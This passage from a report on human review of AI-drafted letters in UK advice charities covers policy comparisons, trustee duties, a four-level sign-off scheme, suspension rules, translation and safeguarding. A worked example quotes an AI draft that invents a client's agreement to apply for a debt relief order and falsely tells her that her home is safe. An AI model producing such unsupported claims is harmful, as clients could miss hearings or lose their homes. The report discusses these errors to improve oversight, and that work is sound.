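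Advisers learned which 45% of letters were sound by checking all of them, and nothing in the results suggests a way to pick these out beforehand, so these letters could not have skipped review. Joseph concludes that someone must always review the output. But Money Advice Trust has not yet decided how much human oversight the finished system will have, and lists "How good is good enough?" among its open questions. The questions from the pilots would make a useful sign-off form, because an adviser has to think about omissions and additions separately to answer them.

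### What charity policies require

Most charities have no tool designed for casework and rely on a general AI policy. Two such policies are the *Protocol for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from Impact Fund, a small American legal nonprofit, and the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) from Catalpa, an international organisation that works to improve public services. The table compares them with the rules Citizens Advice set for Caddy.

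| | Impact Fund | Catalpa | Citizens Advice (Caddy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Team lead approves AI use for each project in advance; the employee checks the output | Team leader, manager or operations staff approve a tool for work use; the person responsible checks the output | Supervisor approves every answer |
| What they check | Primary sources, independent research, signs of bias | Relevance, accuracy, the organisation's quality standards | The answer and its links to trusted sources |
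| Main bans | Confidential information in any generative tool; presenting AI work as one's own | Personal data without a lead's authorisation; final decisions without human oversight | Direct contact between the tool and clients; sources outside the approved list |
| Records | Approved tools | Approved, cautionary and prohibited tools | Advisers' questions and their subjects |

Neither general policy requires staff to record who checked a document or what they compared it with. After a complaint, the charity would know that the tool was on its approved list but not whether anyone had opened the case notes. Impact Fund's policy is more specific about checking and requires employees to go back to primary sources. It also bans confidential information, so staff cannot use AI to draft a client's letter from case notes. The ban is reasonable for an organisation without time for proper review.

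Both policies hold individual employees responsible for what they produce with AI, and Impact Fund can dismiss people who break its rules. A rule against putting client data into a chatbot needs consequences, but if staff expect discipline for every error they approve, they will be slower to report errors they find later, when the client may still have time to act. Catalpa plans to review its policy every six months, which is sensible given how fast the tools change. However, the policy was approved in July 2025 with a review date of December 2005, which shows that human reviewers can also miss wrong dates.

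The Fundraising Regulator, which oversees charitable fundraising in most of the UK, has a short policy for its own staff, *Artificial intelligence (AI) policy*. It requires an authorised staff member to review and approve any work produced with AI and bars staff from putting sensitive data into AI tools.

### What regulators expect of trustees

Trustees are responsible for how a charity is run, even when an employee has signed something off. In *Charities and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, says it expects trustees to ensure that human oversight is in place to prevent material errors. It also warns that they may breach their duties if they make a critical decision on AI-generated advice alone, without reasonable independent checks. At that time the Commission did not plan specific guidance on AI and preferred trustees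 to apply its existing guidance. Its fundraising guidance has mentioned AI-written content since an update in February 2026, as the law firm Withers notes in *Revised CC20*.

In its *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, from December 2025, the Fundraising Regulator says someone should check AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and legality before the charity uses it, and keep a record of the checks in proportion to the risk. It also recommends reporting the results of pilots to the board, and warns against leaving knowledge of AI to one or two trustees. In September 2026 the regulator told companies that sell AI tools or training to charities to reflect the guidance too, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*.

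That guidance covers only fundraising, so charity regulators give an advice charity more detailed instructions on checking an appeal for donations than on checking a letter about an eviction. The charity could sensibly apply the fundraising guidance to both.

Many boards would struggle to supervise staff use of AI. A third have poor AI skills, and 46% of charities have no trustee with digital skills, Civil Society reports. Some boards may not know that staff use AI. In Charity Commission research from 2024, only 3% of trustees said their charity used AI in its operations, while a later study found that 76% of charities did, according to Civil Society's *Charity sector risks public trust as AI use outpaces governance, report warns* (2026). Some of that gap reflects growth in AI use between the two studies.

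Trustees should decide which uses of AI the charity allows and when it must stop using a tool, but they do not need to read the letters. A one-page quarterly report could show them how many letters the tool drafted, what share of seeded errors reviewers caught, which serious errors reached clients, and how many hours reviewers had for checking.

### A procedure with four levels

An adviser could not tell from any of the policies above whether they may sign off a letter about insolvency. Permission to sign off should depend on how much harm an error could do and whether the adviser could recognise the error. The levels below are a suggestion, and no charity has tested them.

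| Level | Examples | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | Deciding to turn someone away; judging whether a child or adult is at risk; replying to someone in danger | A person decides and writes |
| Specialist approval | Advice that could affect someone's home, liberty or immigration status; rules that the author cannot confirm | The author checks the source; a named specialist checks the rules |
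| Author's check | Letters and notes about a conversation the author took part in, on rules they know | The author compares the draft with the notes or recording |
| Sampled check | Minutes of internal meetings; newsletter items; replies about opening hours | No individual check; a manager reads a sample each month |

A document needs the strictest level of sign-off that any of its sentences requires. For example, a reply about opening hours that also mentions a benefit deadline needs at least the author's check. Anyone can move a document to a stricter level, but only a manager should be able to move a type of document to a looser one. The debt advice sector has also begun to develop a shared framework. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) describes a three-level roadmap, from the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI company Wyser,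 that regulators could use to draw up guidance.

Specialist approval works only if specialists have time for it. A specialist with ten hours a month can spend ten minutes on each of 60 letters. If advisers send 100, each letter gets six minutes, and the specialist will probably start to skim. A charity in that position should find more specialist time or limit the number of drafts that need approval.

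### One debt letter from draft to sign-off

Suppose Ms Keogh, whose first letter contained an invented £60 a month, calls the debt charity again in July. Her breathing space has ended and she has fallen behind with her rent. Her adviser, Tom, types these notes: "Call 6 July. Owes £6,140 (council tax £1,840, credit card £3,200, rent £1,100). Asked about DRO. Check effect on tenancy before she decides. Must keep paying rent. Possession hearing 23 July, has to go."

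A DRO, or debt relief order, is a form of insolvency for people with low incomes and few assets. It normally cancels the debts it covers after a year. At a possession hearing, a judge considers whether the landlord, in this case the council, can take back the home. The main paragraph of the AI's draft reads:

> We agreed that you will apply for a debt relief order. This will write off your £6,140 of debt, including your rent arrears, so your home will be safe. Please call us when you are ready to start.

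Before opening the draft, Tom lists what the letter has to tell Ms Keogh. When he reads the draft, he finds that it mentions neither the hearing nor the need to keep paying rent. He then checks each statement against the notes. The total is right, but she had not agreed to apply for anything. The notes also don't support the claim that her home will be safe, and Tom is not sure whether it is true. He asks Ms Keogh to send a photo of the court's letter in case he typed the wrong hearing date.

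The letter could affect whether she keeps her home, so it needs specialist approval. The named approver is Priya, who can submit DRO applications as the charity's approved intermediary. Tom sends Priya the notes, the court's letter and his corrected draft, and asks, "If a DRO covers the rent arrears, can the council still evict her?"

Priya replies that it can. The order would stop the council from collecting the arrears as an ordinary debt, but a court could still order possession because of them. The problem is realistic. In the Child Poverty Action Group's 2026 webinar *Understanding the impact of AI in the advice sector*, Baljit Badesha of Nucleus Legal Advice described clients who search online and arrive already set on a DRO. Advisers then have to ask how it would affect these clients' housing. The answer depends on the tenancy, the landlord and the council's policy, and some clients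 could become homeless.

Priya rewrites the paragraph so that it begins with the hearing, tells Ms Keogh to keep paying her rent, and asks her not to apply for a DRO until they have discussed her tenancy. The log entry takes a few minutes:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Letter | Keogh, call of 6 July; specialist approval |
| Tool | Name and model version; original draft saved |
| Sources opened | Call notes; court's letter, which confirms 23 July |
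| Errors found | Omitted: hearing, paying rent. Invented: agreement to apply. Wrong rule: home safe |
| Question and answer | Can the council still evict? Yes; Priya added a link to the guidance |
| Sign-off | Tom, that the letter matches the call; Priya, that the rules are right |

Two people sign because each could check a different part. Priya did not hear the call, so it would be unfair to hold her responsible for what Ms Keogh agreed to, and Tom could not have confirmed the rule about eviction. For a letter that needs only the author's check, the log can list just the sources opened, the errors found and the author's name.

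### When an approved letter is wrong

Now suppose a colleague approved the original draft while Priya was on leave. On 15 July Ms Keogh mentions that she won't go to the hearing because the letter said her home was safe. Whoever hears this should tell her immediately that the letter was wrong and that she needs to attend on 23 July. They should also ask whether she has stopped paying her rent. The charity should send a replacement letter the same day and explain the mistake in it, so that she knows which letter to trust.

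Other clients may have received the same false reassurance. Someone should search all the saved letters for statements about DROs and rent, and phone anyone whose letter contains the mistake. Making this search possible is the main practical reason to keep a copy of every draft and every letter sent.

The charity should decide in advance when to suspend the tool. If an error could recur, as this one could, the charity should stop using the tool for that type of letter the same day. It can resume once it has changed the tool's instructions or sources and tested the result on old cases. Any approver should be allowed to suspend the tool, but a manager who did not approve the faulty letter should decide when to restart it.

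The charity should set a number of isolated errors in a month at which it suspends the whole tool. Suppose it sends 400 letters a month and learns of a serious error in one of every 400 on average. It will learn of at least one in 63% of months, so suspending the tool after a single error would leave it out of use much of the time. At that rate, the charity will learn of three or more in only 8% of months, but if the rate rises to four in 400, it will do so in 76% of months. Three is a workable limit on these figures, though trustees may want a lower one if the errors concern people's homes or safety.

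A charity should also pause its use of the tool, even if no client has complained, when reviewers catch fewer seeded errors than the trustees' minimum or when the supplier changes the model. After a model change, the pause should last until someone has run the new version on past cases. A charity can follow these rules only if it can still write its letters without the tool. One that has already cut staff to match the time saved is likely to keep using the tool when it should pause.

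### One adviser, or a team of volunteers

A charity with a single adviser has nobody to give specialist approval and may not be able to pay for help. In AdviceUK's 2026 member survey, half of the organisations that responded had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. AdviceUK also notes that smaller organisations often lack money for AI tools, training and safeguards.

The adviser can still use AI for letters that need only the author's check. For letters that need a stricter check, it is safest for the adviser to write without AI and phone a specialist support line about any rules they can't confirm. Rereading a draft the next morning may help the adviser notice an omission, but it won't help with rules they don't know. A second AI model may flag problems, but it should not count as the approver because it cannot accept responsibility for the letter.

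Two small charities could also check each other's work. If each adviser re-checked ten of the other's letters a month against the notes, at ten minutes a letter, it would take each of them an hour and 40 minutes. They could also plant errors for each other to find, which someone working alone can't do. They would need a written agreement on confidentiality, and should tell clients that another charity may see their letters.

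Volunteers can review some things well, although at Citizens Advice, where volunteers work as advisers, only supervisors approve Caddy's answers. A volunteer who has done the reviewer course can compare a letter with the notes as well as anyone, but someone who comes in every other Thursday may not have heard that a benefit rule changed last week. The charity should therefore list the subjects that each volunteer may approve, and update the list when the rules change. Volunteers also need someone to ask during their shift. Otherwise they will either approve a letter they have doubts about or leave it until their next visit, by which time a deadline may have passed.

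### Translations that the reviewer cannot read

AI makes it cheap to write to clients in their own language, and Money Advice Trust is preparing a better translation service for its web messaging. But an adviser who can't read Tigrinya can't check a Tigrinya letter before signing it off. The translation could, for example, have lost the meaning or urgency of "You must keep paying your rent".

The charity can also split the sign-off for translated letters. The adviser approves the English letter, and someone who reads both languages confirms that the translation matches it. For letters that need specialist approval, I would not send a translation without this check. If nobody is available to do it, the adviser can explain the letter by phone through an interpreter and send the English version, so the client has a record to show others.

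Advisers who cannot read a translated letter often check it by having another tool translate it back into English. This may reveal a missing paragraph or a changed date. But the second tool may turn a clumsy sentence into fluent English, so the adviser does not see how the letter reads to the client. An adviser can also check names, sums and dates without knowing the language, if the numbers are in familiar digits. For paragraphs that recur, such as how to prepare for a hearing, it is cheaper to pay a professional translator once and reuse the text unchanged.

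Translation in a live chat is harder to check because the client's messages pass through the tool as well. If the tool drops "not" from "I have not opened the court letter", the adviser will answer the wrong question. Adviser and client can reduce the risk by repeating dates and decisions in short sentences and confirming them one at a time. Until the charity has tested the tool in the client's language, staff should use live translation only to book appointments and ask simple questions, and should arrange an interpreter for the advice.

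### Urgent safeguarding messages

Caddy takes an average of four minutes to provide an approved answer, which is quick for a benefits question but far too slow for a client who writes on webchat that her partner is outside and has threatened to kill her. Sending her an unchecked AI draft would also be unsafe, because it might offer sympathy but leave out the emergency number.

The charity can review replies to urgent messages in advance. Its safeguarding lead writes and approves a few short replies, such as one that tells the client to call 999 if she is in danger now. A second person checks that the phone numbers work. The adviser on duty can send a reply at once without asking anyone, add their own words, and call the emergency services if the client cannot. They should tell the safeguarding lead straight away, but must not wait for an answer before acting.

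AI can sort incoming messages and move those that mention violence or self-harm to the top of the queue. People in danger do not always use the expected words, so someone also has to read the unflagged messages within a set time. If the charity has nobody on duty in the evening, the chat window should say so and give the emergency numbers, rather than let an AI continue the conversation. The Scottish charity regulator, OSCR, tells trustees in *Charity trustees duties* to have correct procedures and adequate checks in place before things go wrong. For a service that uses AI, those checks should include sending a test message outside office hours.

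Afterwards, the adviser should write the safeguarding note from memory and the chat log before looking at any AI summary. Social workers or the police may act on the note that same night, so a colleague should check it against the log as soon as the client is safe. If the note contains a mistake, the colleague should phone anyone who has already received it.
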